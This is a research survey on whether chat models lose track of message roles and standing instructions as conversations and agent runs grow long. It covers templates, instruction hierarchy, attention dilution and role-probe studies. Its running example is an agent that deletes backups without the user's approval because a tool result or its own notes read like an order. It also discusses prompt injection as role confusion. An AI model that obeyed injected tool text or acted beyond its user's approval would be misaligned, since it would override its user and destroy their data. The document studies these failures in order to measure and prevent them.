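# How role boundaries erode as conversations and agent trajectories grow longer

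## What roles are and how they could erode

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large language model trained to hold a conversation. The text it works from comes from several sources, and a role is the source that a piece of text is assigned to. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), user (the person typing), assistant (the model's own output) and tool (text from tools such as a search engine or a command line). Some models have a further role for the assistant's private reasoning.

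Because of role labels, a request to delete a file is an order if the user makes it, but only information if it appears in a web page. Conversations have become very long, especially when a model works as an agent, calling tools for hours with little human input. A model may lose track of who said what as the text accumulates. This is hard to check, partly because several different failures look alike from outside, and partly because a boundary that was weak from the first message can be mistaken for one that eroded.

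### From a list of messages to one sequence

Programmers store a chat as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template converts this list into the single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model receives, with role tags marking where each message begins and ends. The central point of Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* is that every model of this type, chat-trained or not, simply continues a sequence of tokens.

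With the tags put into words, a short exchange with a file-management agent reaches the model roughly like this:

> (system message begins) You manage files on the company server. (message ends) (user message begins) Free up some disk space. Do not delete anything until I approve. (message ends) (assistant message begins) Call the tool that lists folders by size. (message ends) (tool message begins) backups-2023, 41 GB; old-logs, 12 GB. (message ends) (assistant message begins)

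Each phrase in parentheses stands for one or a few special tokens. The opening tag names the role, and the end-of-turn token closes the message. The sequence ends with an opening assistant tag because the model writes the rest. Hugging Face warns that if the template leaves out that last tag, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Templates differ from model to model, and some put role boundaries in odd places. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, the template for the open model Qwen3 puts a multiplication tool's answer inside a block that opens with the user tag.

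The program around the model is called the harness. It builds the context, runs tool calls, and passes messages in and out. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the context, and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. Before the first request, Codex inserts a message about file permissions under the developer role (a role for the application's programmers, ranking between system and user) and a description of the working directory under the user role. If the directory changes partway through, Codex adds another message under the user role that the user did not type.

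OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, uses the role field to specify the source of each message, but it also treats the user role as a catch-all for data that OpenAI wants to provide to the model. A "user" message therefore may not come from the human. Developers can also send "assistant" messages that no model generated. So the label and the actual author can be different, defensible answers to the question "who wrote this?" Turn attribution, meaning knowledge of which role wrote a given message, concerns the label.

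### Why the boundaries hold at all

Nothing in the standard architecture enforces roles. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that chat models operate on linear sequences of tokens and have no built-in handling for roles. Software can control who inserts a role tag but not how the tag affects the model, which depends on training. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model but use different tokens to mark a user's message, and each performs much worse with the wrong ones. Likewise, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a format called harmony and warns that they will not work correctly without it. Some researchers have tried to build the distinction between roles into the model. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists one such method, which adds a segment marker to the tokens' numerical representations.

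The tags began as a formatting trick. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recall in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that an early language model given "What is 1+1?" might respond with another sum, so people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" to get an answer. Developers later replaced these words with formal tags inserted by software, and added roles as engineering needs arose. A user tag should now mark outside text that needs a response, an assistant tag the model's own words, and a tool tag material the model should use but never obey.

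A language model learns by predicting the next token, and the training loss measures how badly it predicts. During chat training, developers usually count the loss only on the assistant's tokens. For example, the small library documented in chat-bricks' *Basic usage* labels all other tokens -100, a conventional code for "ignore". The model still uses user and tool text to make its predictions, but this stage of training does not teach it to produce that text.

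It does not remove the ability either. Earlier training on a huge body of text taught the base model to continue almost anything, including the human side of a dialogue, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. Normally, generation stops before the model writes the user's next message. The model has learned to finish a reply with an end-of-turn token, and the serving software halts when that token appears. In vLLM, a program for running models, *harmony_utils* has a function that looks up the relevant stop tokens. The harness then waits for a real user. The software opens the assistant's turn but relies on the model to end it. If the model writes something resembling a user message before it produces the stop token, the software does not halt, and people who use coding agents have reported invented user messages of this kind.

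### Which instruction prevails

Knowing the source of an instruction does not settle whether to follow it. For that, developers train models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking in which system instructions outrank user instructions and tool output has no right to command. Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's version as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Go through the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Then:

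Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

In the example above, the user's instruction rules out every response that deletes a file before approval. Suppose a log file contains the line "remove old backups immediately". None of the remaining responses complies with that line, so it has no effect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is stricter and gives tool and assistant messages no authority unless a higher instruction delegates some. If a web page contained the line "reply in French" and nothing conflicted with it, the model would have to comply under the procedure but not under the *Model Spec*.

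Neither version makes an instruction expire as a conversation grows longer. Under the *Model Spec*, an instruction stops applying if it conflicts with a higher one, if a later message at the same level supersedes it, or if the assistant suspects the instruction was a mistake. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the assistant should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the changes named in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other things, such as teenage users and false premises.

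Models follow the hierarchy imperfectly even in short conversations, so an agent that lets a log file overrule its user after 150,000 tokens might have done the same after 500. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that an attacking model composed during training. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness against human attackers who adapted their attempts rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) teaches models to treat a high-priority instruction as a function and a low-priority one as the data fed into it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as partly a target that the company's production models do not yet fully meet.

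### Four failures and a lookalike

Suppose the user of the file-management agent tells it, "do not delete anything until I approve." Over the next 150,000 tokens, the context fills with directory listings, logs and the agent's own notes. The agent then deletes the backups without the user's approval.

Role erosion may be a failure of attribution, in which the model treats an instruction as its own remark or as a line from a configuration file and so gives it little weight. The model can also make the opposite error and treat its own words, such as "approved, go ahead" in its planning notes, as the user's. This is arguably worse because people grant permission through the user role.

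The model may also delete the files because a tool result told it to, even though it could correctly say who gave the instruction if asked. This is a failure of hierarchy, because the model can identify the source but fails to rank it correctly. An observer who sees only the deletion cannot tell this failure from misattribution. Ye and colleagues raise this problem about behavioural studies in general, since a model may have misperceived the role, or perceived it correctly and ignored the hierarchy.

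Perhaps no tool result contained anything about deleting. The agent had a disk to clear, found large old folders, and deleted them as though the early instruction were absent. This is instruction drift, a decline over a conversation in compliance with an earlier instruction that nobody withdrew. *IH-Benchmark* distinguishes instruction following, whether a model satisfies a given instruction, from instruction hierarchy, which instruction prevails when sources conflict. Drift is a problem of instruction following because it can occur without a conflicting command, even when the model knows exactly who said what.

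Persona drift is a shift, over a conversation, away from an assigned character or the default assistant manner. For example, an agent's persona has drifted if the system message specified a cautious, formal administrator and the agent now writes like a casual colleague. The agent may still wait for approval every time. A change of manner could make a hasty deletion more likely, but that claim needs separate evidence.

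A change in the text itself can be mistaken for role erosion. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT truncates conversations that are too long for the model to process, and that the user may not know which parts the model still receives. Codex compacts its context, replacing older material with a summary once the token count passes a threshold. Bolin reports that in an early implementation, the new input was an assistant message containing the summary. The user's prohibition would then survive only in the model's paraphrase, if at all.

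Smaller alterations to the model's input matter too. Many reasoning models lose their private reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrives, according to a contributor to *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, although some newer Claude models keep it by default. If an agent had reminded itself in that reasoning to wait for approval, the reminder would be gone. Chat templates can also be faulty. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user of gpt-oss-120b reports that its published template departed from OpenAI's specification, mostly around tool calls. In all these cases, one has to inspect the sequence the model actually received before concluding that the model forgot something.

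### What would show erosion with length

The most direct evidence would come from placing the same message in contexts of different lengths, such as 2,000, 20,000 and 150,000 tokens, and asking the model which role wrote it. If accuracy falls as the context grows while the content, the position of the message and the number of turns stay fixed, length is part of the cause. If accuracy is equally poor at every length, the model has trouble identifying roles, but its role boundaries are not eroding.

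A test of whether a model tracks who wrote a message needs to control for content, because the wording can reveal the author. "Do not delete anything until I approve" sounds like a user, so a model could attribute it correctly without using the role tag. A good test would therefore put the same sentence in a user message in some trials and in a tool result in others. It would also ask the model what the message said, because a model that cannot recall the sentence has a memory problem, and its wrong guess about the author is little evidence that it confuses roles.

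Position is a confound because it is correlated with role in ordinary conversations, where system text nearly always comes first. When Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to detect roles in a model's internal activity, they controlled for this by wrapping identical text in each role's tags and adding filler so that the text sat at matching positions. Experiments that just use longer natural transcripts lack this control.

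Let p be the number of tokens before the message, m the length of the message, and d the number of tokens between the message and the question, so that the total length is L = p + m + d. If the message's position is fixed, adding text after it increases total length and distance by the same amount, so either could have caused a decline in accuracy. A second series could add text before the message, which keeps the distance fixed but changes the position. If accuracy falls when text is added after the message but holds steady when text is added before it, distance is the better explanation. If accuracy falls in both series, total length becomes a serious candidate, though distance and position could each be contributing.

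The number of turns is another separate variable. Bolin counts everything from a user's input to the agent's final reply as one turn, and notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. An agent might therefore accumulate 150,000 tokens in one turn, while a customer-service chat with 300 tokens per exchange would need 500 turns to reach that length. The chat would have far more switches between user and assistant but far less tool output. To vary length alone, an experimenter would have to lengthen the existing messages rather than add new ones.

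## Why a fixed instruction loses attention as text accumulates

An early instruction can stop having an effect even though it is still in the context. The usual explanation is that its share of attention shrinks. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all chat models, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The total amount of attention is fixed, so if it is spread evenly, an instruction gets a smaller share as text accumulates. Experiments are needed to tell whether this weakens the instruction's effect on behaviour and, separately, whether the model loses track of who gave it.

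### The arithmetic of dilution

When a transformer processes a token, each of its attention heads gives every token so far a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The head then multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds up the results. A model repeats this in many heads and many layers.

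Suppose an instruction is P tokens long and t tokens follow it. If all the logits are equal, the instruction's share of the attention is P/(P + t). This share shrinks as t grows, an effect called attention dilution. With equal logits, a 500-token system message gets 25% of the attention in a 2,000-token context and 0.25% in a 200,000-token one.

Trained heads do not spread attention evenly. If each instruction token has a logit higher by b than the tokens that follow, its weight grows by a factor of e^b, and the share becomes Pe^b/(Pe^b + t). To hold 25%, Pe^b has to equal t/3. With P = 500 and t = 199,500, that makes e^b equal to 133, so b is about 4.9. The share of a 500-token instruction then varies with context length as follows:

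| Logit advantage b | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 71% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 4.9 | 98% | 77% | 25% |

A fixed advantage b cannot keep the instruction's share of attention constant as the later text grows. If b is large enough to give the instruction 25% of the attention in a long context, it gives the instruction 98% in a short one, leaving almost nothing for the user's question. To hold the share steady, b must rise by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) every time the later text grows tenfold.

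The formula also treats all later tokens as alike, but their logits can differ. If b is 4.9, a single later token whose logit matches the instruction's takes as much attention as 133 neutral ones. The content of the later text can therefore matter more than its length.

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) builds the required growth into the model by multiplying every logit by s·log n, where n is the context length and s is a number that each head learns. A logit gap of g then becomes s·g·log n. If s·g is above 1, the exponentiated gap grows faster than the number of competing tokens and attention stays concentrated, but if s·g is below 1, the favoured token's share still falls towards zero. Nakanishi chose the logarithm after letting a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for each context length and finding that the learned values closely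 followed log n.

After training on sequences of 1,024 tokens, a model with Scalable-Softmax could retrieve a seven-digit number from contexts about ten times as long, while the standard model failed on all but short contexts. Part of that gap may exist because Nakanishi raised a parameter of the position encoding fiftyfold before the test without retraining, and the standard model then performed poorly even at its original length. Switching to Scalable-Softmax after pretraining helped much less than using it from the start. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that Scalable-Softmax improved length generalisation with almost every position encoding tested, and *TabICLv2* (2026) cites a theoretical result that log n scaling is necessary to keep attention sharp. The experiments on text tested only number retrieval, which is easier than obeying a standing instruction.

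### Where most of the attention goes

Raw attention shares are hard to interpret because much of the attention goes to a token with almost no content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B, a large open model, falls on the marker that opens the sequence. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. Attention to the first token has little effect on the head's output because that token's value vector tends to be small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually small key and value vectors at the first token.

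Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks keep tokens from blending into one another too much. When they removed the opening marker from the input of Gemma 7B, changing one word disturbed the representations of other tokens far more than with the marker in place.

A system message is also at the start of the context, so a measurement that counts the opening marker as part of the message will mostly record attention to the sink. The sink also leaves less attention for everything else. In a 4,096-token sample from a multi-turn agent, *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that a conventionally fine-tuned model put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context. If a sink took 80% and the rest were uniform, the 500-token message in a 200,000-token context would receive 0.05% of the attention instead of 0.25%. But the sink reduces attention to the instruction and to the other text in the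 same proportion, so the instruction's share relative to that text doesn't change.

### Two chatbots in conversation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) connected dilution with drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. One copy played the user and the other was the agent being tested. Each had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", from a set of 100 that covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember.

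To measure compliance in round i, the researchers replaced the user's message in that round with a probe question and had the agent answer again. For the French prompt, they asked what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating how likely it was to be French. The probe left the original conversation intact, so a test in round three could not affect round four.

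In 200 eight-round conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B's compliance with its system prompt declined significantly as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 declined less, by about 10%. The agent also began to follow the simulated user's system prompt, though it had seen only the messages written under that prompt. It may have been imitating its conversation partner or confusing the partner's manner with its own, and the scores don't show which. Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the user had no system prompt, and they concluded that the simulated user's prompt did not account for the drift.

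They then looked for a cause in the attention weights of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. In 12 conversations, they tracked the share of attention that one head in layer 24 gave to the system prompt. The share stayed nearly constant while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies.

Simple dilution does not predict this pattern. With a 20-token system prompt, a 200-token user message and a 200-token reply, uniform attention would cause the prompt's share to fall from 9.1% to 4.8% within the reply. Li and colleagues point out that uniform attention would produce a smooth decline regardless of turn boundaries.

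One explanation is geometric. In a simplified transformer, if the vectors for the system prompt lie within a narrow cone, the tokens the model generates stay close to that cone. Text from outside, such as user messages, widens the cone, so the system prompt takes up a smaller share of it. On this account, the system prompt loses attention mainly because of text the model did not write. Tool results in an agent run would presumably have the same effect as user messages. However, the theory leaves out much of a real transformer, and its result on how user text fills the space assumes randomly drawn tokens. It also compares the volumes of cones, which are only a proxy for attention.

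The drop in attention is relevant to roles because it coincides with a change of speaker. The cause could be the role tags, the user's different vocabulary, or something else about the boundary. Swapping the tags while keeping the text identical would help identify it. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) later confirmed the general decline and reports that attention to any single earlier turn falls as a dialogue lengthens.

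Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that drift and declining attention occur together. As a partial test, they devised split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention at every step without retraining. It raises a share π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest so that the total remains 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the 0.25% from the earlier example becomes 5%. The share still shrinks as text accumulates, but more slowly, falling as 1/√t where it would have fallen as 1/t.

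Split-softmax improved compliance by increasing attention to the system prompt, but stronger settings lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same was true of the two alternatives that Li and colleagues tried on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One repeated the system prompt before user messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and amplifies the difference. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did as well as the alternatives or better on average. It was stronger early in the conversation, whereas repetition was stronger in later turns but used up context. Guidance helped greatly in the first round and much less afterwards. The improvement from extra attention supports the attention explanation, but the comparison used only five system prompts, in twenty pairings, and it does not show that lost attention caused the original drift.

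### How much of a prompt remains

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measures the prompt's effect on a model's hidden states, the vectors that represent each token after each layer, rather than the attention the prompt receives. Xiang runs a model twice, with different prompts followed by the same text, and compares the hidden states. Since the later text is identical, any difference between the two runs comes from the prompt.

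Call the prompts x and x′ and the shared continuation c. The prompt offset at layer l, after t tokens of the continuation, is

Δₗ(t; c) = hₗ(x′ followed by c, t) − hₗ(x followed by c, t)

where hₗ is the hidden state. Xiang used passages from Wikipedia as continuations, averaged the offset over several of them to isolate what they had in common, and fitted its size to a power law, t^(−α). If the offset simply followed the prompt's share of uniform attention, α would be 1 over long stretches.

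Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models with random weights. A tenfold increase in t leaves 45% of the offset at α = 0.35, 25% at 0.6 and 10% at 1. The prompt's effect therefore faded more slowly than uniform dilution suggests, but faster in trained models than in untrained ones. The size of the initial difference hardly affected the rate. In the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m, a small open research model, α was 0.69 for prompts that differed in one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

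Prompt information can reach a later token in two ways. On the direct path, the token attends to the prompt itself. On the relay path, it attends to a token in between that has already absorbed something from the prompt. Relay explains why forgetting can be slower than dilution, and it also explains the form of Xiang's theorem. After the first layer only the direct path exists, so the offset at position i is at most proportional to P/i. In the second layer, a token can also read the offsets of the tokens before it. The average of P/j over all positions j up to i is roughly P·log(i)/i, so the second layer adds a factor of log i. Each further layer adds another, and for a model with L layers the bound after t tokens is

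O(P(log t)^(L−1)/t)

The prompt's effect on the next token therefore eventually vanishes if the intervening text is held fixed. The theorem applies only when logits are bounded, so it does not cover Scalable-Softmax.

The theorem's bound is informative only when t is much larger than P·e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits that a token assigns. In the untrained Pythia-160m, the typical gap was about 2. After training, it was 17 to 18 in the early layers, so e^Δ exceeded ten million. With a 30-token prompt, the theorem would start to constrain the model only after hundreds of millions of tokens, and Xiang's longest measurements covered about 2,000. As Xiang says, the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts the exponents measured in trained models. A gap of 17 is also far more than the advantage of 4.9 that a head needs to keep 25% of its attention on a 500-token instruction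 in a 200,000-token context, so the mathematics allows a well-trained head to do this.

The evidence on relay is clearest early in training. In the untrained Pythia-160m, relay supplied 73% to 97% of the late offset from the second layer upwards, and it barely decayed in the deep layers. After roughly a billion tokens of training, relay was decaying noticeably and forgetting had sped up. By the end of training, relay still made up about half of the late offset in the deeper layers, but the two paths partly cancelled each other, so their separate rates no longer explained the total.

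To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang added a bias of s·log((q + 1)/P) to the logits between each later token, at position q, and the prompt. The bias grows with q, as needed to counter dilution, and s sets its strength. In the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m, full strength (s = 1) cut α from 0.65 to 0.25 but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 16.1%. Half strength lowered α to 0.48 and raised perplexity by 2.6%. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation, which lowered α only to 0.63 at half strength and 0.53 at full strength. A bias tuned separately for each head stopped or reversed the forgetting but raised perplexity by at least 140%. That result is hard to apply to a normally functioning model, so the milder settings are better evidence that dilution contributes.

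The bias also changed behaviour. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer only in French and had it generate 2,048 tokens. The proportion of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% at s = 0.5. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but the proportion of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended, and much of this discussion was filler.

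In eight-turn conversations that ended naturally, the echo in late turns stayed at its normal level. The proportion of conversations entirely in French rose from 78% to 84% or 91%, depending on the strength of the bias. Each condition had only 32 conversations, so Xiang treats this as a trend. A constant bias of the same average strength gave 84% and 88%, so the benefit seems to have come from the extra attention rather than from its growth over time. This is unsurprising in a short test, because at s = 0.25 the growing bias increases by only about 0.6 when the context becomes ten times longer. The growth should matter more for an agent whose context goes from 2,000 tokens to 200,000.

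An instruction to write in French may also be unusually easy to keep following. When Xiang let the models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from a short stretch of output 512 tokens later, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where chance was 50%. One-word details of the prompt were no longer recoverable. The hidden-state offset for language faded much like the others, so the language apparently persisted because each French sentence made another French sentence likely. An agent can obey "Do not delete anything until I approve" without writing anything that repeats the rule, so its output need not reinforce the rule in the same way. Tests with French could therefore understate how quickly prohibitions lose their effect.

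All of Xiang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the contexts stopped at about 2,000 tokens. The offset measurements used models that had only been pretrained, and the prompts were ordinary sentences with no chat template or roles. If the offset kept decaying with α = 0.6 from 2,000 tokens to 200,000, 6% of it would remain, but there is little reason to trust that extrapolation. In the trained Qwen models, the decay had already slowed in most layers by the end of the measured range.

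### From attention to behaviour

If dilution alone made models fail, adding neutral text would be enough to cause failures. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this with a small retrieval task. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu surrounded the statement with either neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or similar statements about codes, keeping the statement's position and the total length the same.

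Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly in 96% to 100% of trials with neutral text at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but in only 11% to 21% with the similar statements. The drop came mainly from statements that gave the river a different code. Statements in the same format about other things had little effect on accuracy in the shorter contexts where Liu could separate the two.

Liu picked the eight attention heads that attended most to the correct statement in a short context and measured how much attention they gave it in each of 126,473 trials with five models. Depending on the model, this explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the surrounding text hurt the answer, while length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance barely changed until the share of attention on the correct statement fell to about 0.35, then dropped steeply. These results fit the softmax formula, in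 which a few competing tokens with high logits outweigh thousands of neutral ones. However, they are correlations, since Liu did not change the attention directly.

This suggests that a few later lines about what to delete and when may distract the file-management agent from the user's prohibition more than 150,000 tokens of directory listings do. The comparison is limited because Liu's question named the river, which gave the attention heads something to match, whereas the agent has to apply the prohibition when it considers a deletion, without anyone asking what the user said.

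Performance can also fall for reasons other than dilution. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the relevant parts of 970 out of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy in solving them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy still fell when Du and colleagues masked the irrelevant tokens, which prevented dilution because those tokens received no attention.

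Liu disputes that masking isolates the effect of length, because it leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models do not encounter in training. In Liu's retrieval task, masking 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. But Liu also found that about 4,000 tokens of visible blank space lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score from 59.1% to 36.0%. Liu's objection to the masking experiment is a good one, though some kinds of padding evidently do interfere with problem-solving, and neither study establishes why.

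More attention does not always mean more influence. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks by 16% to 24%. This made no difference to retrieval in GPT-2 and a small Llama model, gave mixed results in a third model and may have harmed a fourth. They tested distances under 100 tokens and boosted words like "of", so the result does not contradict Xiang's success with a boosted instruction. It does show that the effect of extra attention depends on what the boosted tokens contribute.

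In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) explain why a token's attention weight alone is a misleading measure of its contribution to the output of attention. That contribution is the product of the attention weight, the length of the token's value vector relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A token with a large weight adds little if its value vector is short, and it works against the output if its value vector points the other way. In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they removed the tokens that different measures ranked as important and observed how much the model's predictions worsened. Raw attention weights were the worst of the four measures at identifying the tokens that mattered.

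Chaining attention weights across layers does not solve the problem. *RIFT* (2026) compares several scores with the actual effect of replacing each token in 576 prompts. The two standard chaining methods, attention rollout and attention flow, did clearly worse than a score based on a single path through the attention weights. Xiang also found that attention on the prompt matched the rate of forgetting only for a brief period early in training. Before that, it missed information relayed through other tokens, and afterwards attention sinks distorted it. Falling attention to the system message is therefore a reason to test whether the model still obeys it, but not a substitute for the test.

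### Influence and attribution

Li and colleagues measured whether a model still obeyed an instruction, and Xiang measured whether a prompt's content still affected later hidden states. Neither asked the model who had written any of the text. Asking could draw the model's attention back to an instruction it had been ignoring, much as Liu's question drew attention back to the river.

The structure of these models also gives a reason to expect attribution to hold up better than influence. Each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so later text cannot alter the hidden states the model has already computed for the user's prohibition. If those states include the fact that the words followed a user tag, that information is still there 150,000 tokens later, as long as the harness has not changed the earlier context. Dilution can still reduce how much later tokens draw on those states.

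Dilution could, however, damage attribution inside a single long message. Suppose a three-token tag opens a tool result of 50,000 tokens. Even if the last token attended only to that message, uniform attention would give the tag a share of just 0.006%. The model would then have to rely on heads that pick out tags, on information relayed through the tokens in between, or on the style of the text. If dilution does cause role errors, they should depend on the length of the message, m, rather than its distance from the question, d, and so be more common near the end of long tool results than in short, old user messages.

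Xiang's method could test part of this. An experimenter could put the same sentence under a user tag in one run and a tool tag in another, add the same continuation to both, and measure how quickly the offset fades. This would show how long the label keeps affecting later tokens. Testing whether the sentence's own hidden states still carry the label would require a role probe, a classifier like those Ye and colleagues trained to detect roles.

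## How models represent roles, and the effect of position

Role probes use a model's hidden states to estimate which role it assigns to a piece of text, without relying on its later behavior. In the few models that researchers have examined, probe results suggest that writing style and position can outweigh role tags, so role boundaries look weak from the first message. There is little evidence from hidden states on whether these boundaries weaken further over a long conversation.

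### How a role probe works

A classifier trained on real conversations could learn to recognise each role by its wording and ignore the tags. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text that belongs to no role. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from pretraining datasets and made five copies of each, one in the tags of each role, including private reasoning. The copies differ only in their tags and in filler that keeps their positions comparable, so any systematic difference between the hidden states of the same word must come from the tags.

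For each layer of the model, Ye and colleagues then trained a multinomial logistic regression on the hidden states of the passage's tokens, leaving out the tags themselves. Given a hidden state h, the probe scores each role r and applies the softmax function:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·h + bₖ)

The probe learns the weights w and b. Ye and colleagues call a token's probability for the user role its "Userness", and define Systemness, Toolness and Assistantness in the same way. They call the score for private reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought". They mostly report readings from the middle layers.

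A probe had to pass two checks before use. It had to predict the tags around neutral passages unseen in training, and identify the roles in ordinary, correctly tagged conversations despite never having trained on dialogue. Passing the first check means that a tag detectably affects how the model represents the text that follows it, in messages of about 1,000 tokens. The experiment does not cover tool results of 50,000 tokens, where the text can be much further from its tag.

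### Style against tags

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. They ran the conversation through the model three times: with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single pair of user tags. The average scores hardly changed:

| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
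| User's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probes had learned only the effect of tags, yet they gave almost the same readings when there were no tags. In the last column, all the text officially belongs to the user, but the reasoning has a Userness of only 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style act on the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect.

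Some stylistic cues are as small as a missing space. In this model's chat template, reasoning starts directly after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. The token without the space strongly raises CoTness by itself, but the one with the space does not.

The result also held in a larger test with four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations, had each model rewrite the assistant's replies in its own style, and put each whole conversation inside tool tags. The users' text kept a Userness of 76% to 88%, and its Toolness never exceeded 20%. The assistant's replies kept an Assistantness of 85% to 98%. In attacks on gpt-oss-20b, the model was more likely to comply with text that registered more strongly as a trusted role.

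Even in a short context, the file-management agent could therefore represent the log line "remove old backups immediately" or its own note "approved, go ahead" as coming from the user, because each sounds like a person giving an order.

The tags had some effect. Replacing user tags with tool tags lowered the Userness of user-written text from 99.7% to 87.6% in gpt-oss-20b, though only from 88.2% to 85.2% in gpt-oss-120b. The method works only if a model's roles are linearly separable, that is, if a weighted sum of the hidden state's components can tell them apart. User and assistant text were separable in every model that Ye and colleagues tried, but private reasoning was separable less often. The model they used in their most detailed experiments, gpt-oss-20b, separates all the roles unusually well.

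### Position and the system role

Several research groups have found that moving an instruction from the system message to the user message often doesn't change a model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues suspected that models recognise system text by its position, much as they recognise other roles by style. To test this, they removed all the tags from 200 conversations and shuffled the turns. They then inserted the standard system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, which begins "You are ChatGPT", at token 100 with its correct tags.

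Systemness was close to 100% for the untagged text at the very beginning and fell almost continuously from there. It did not jump at token 100, where the real system prompt began, as it would have if the tags mattered most. The system prompt scored only about 5%, much the same as the untagged text just before it. When the system prompt came at the start, Systemness still fell rapidly with position. The probe is unlikely to have introduced this pattern, because its training passages were at the same positions for every role.

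Ye and colleagues also checked whether these readings predict behaviour. They used 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, and recorded the ratio of Systemness to Userness before the model began to answer. A logistic regression on this ratio predicted, with an AUC of 0.74, whether the model would follow the user's instruction. Given one random case where the model followed the user's instruction and one where it did not, the regression would rank them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Regressions on the number of tokens and on the average size of the activations had AUCs of 0.59 and 0.60.

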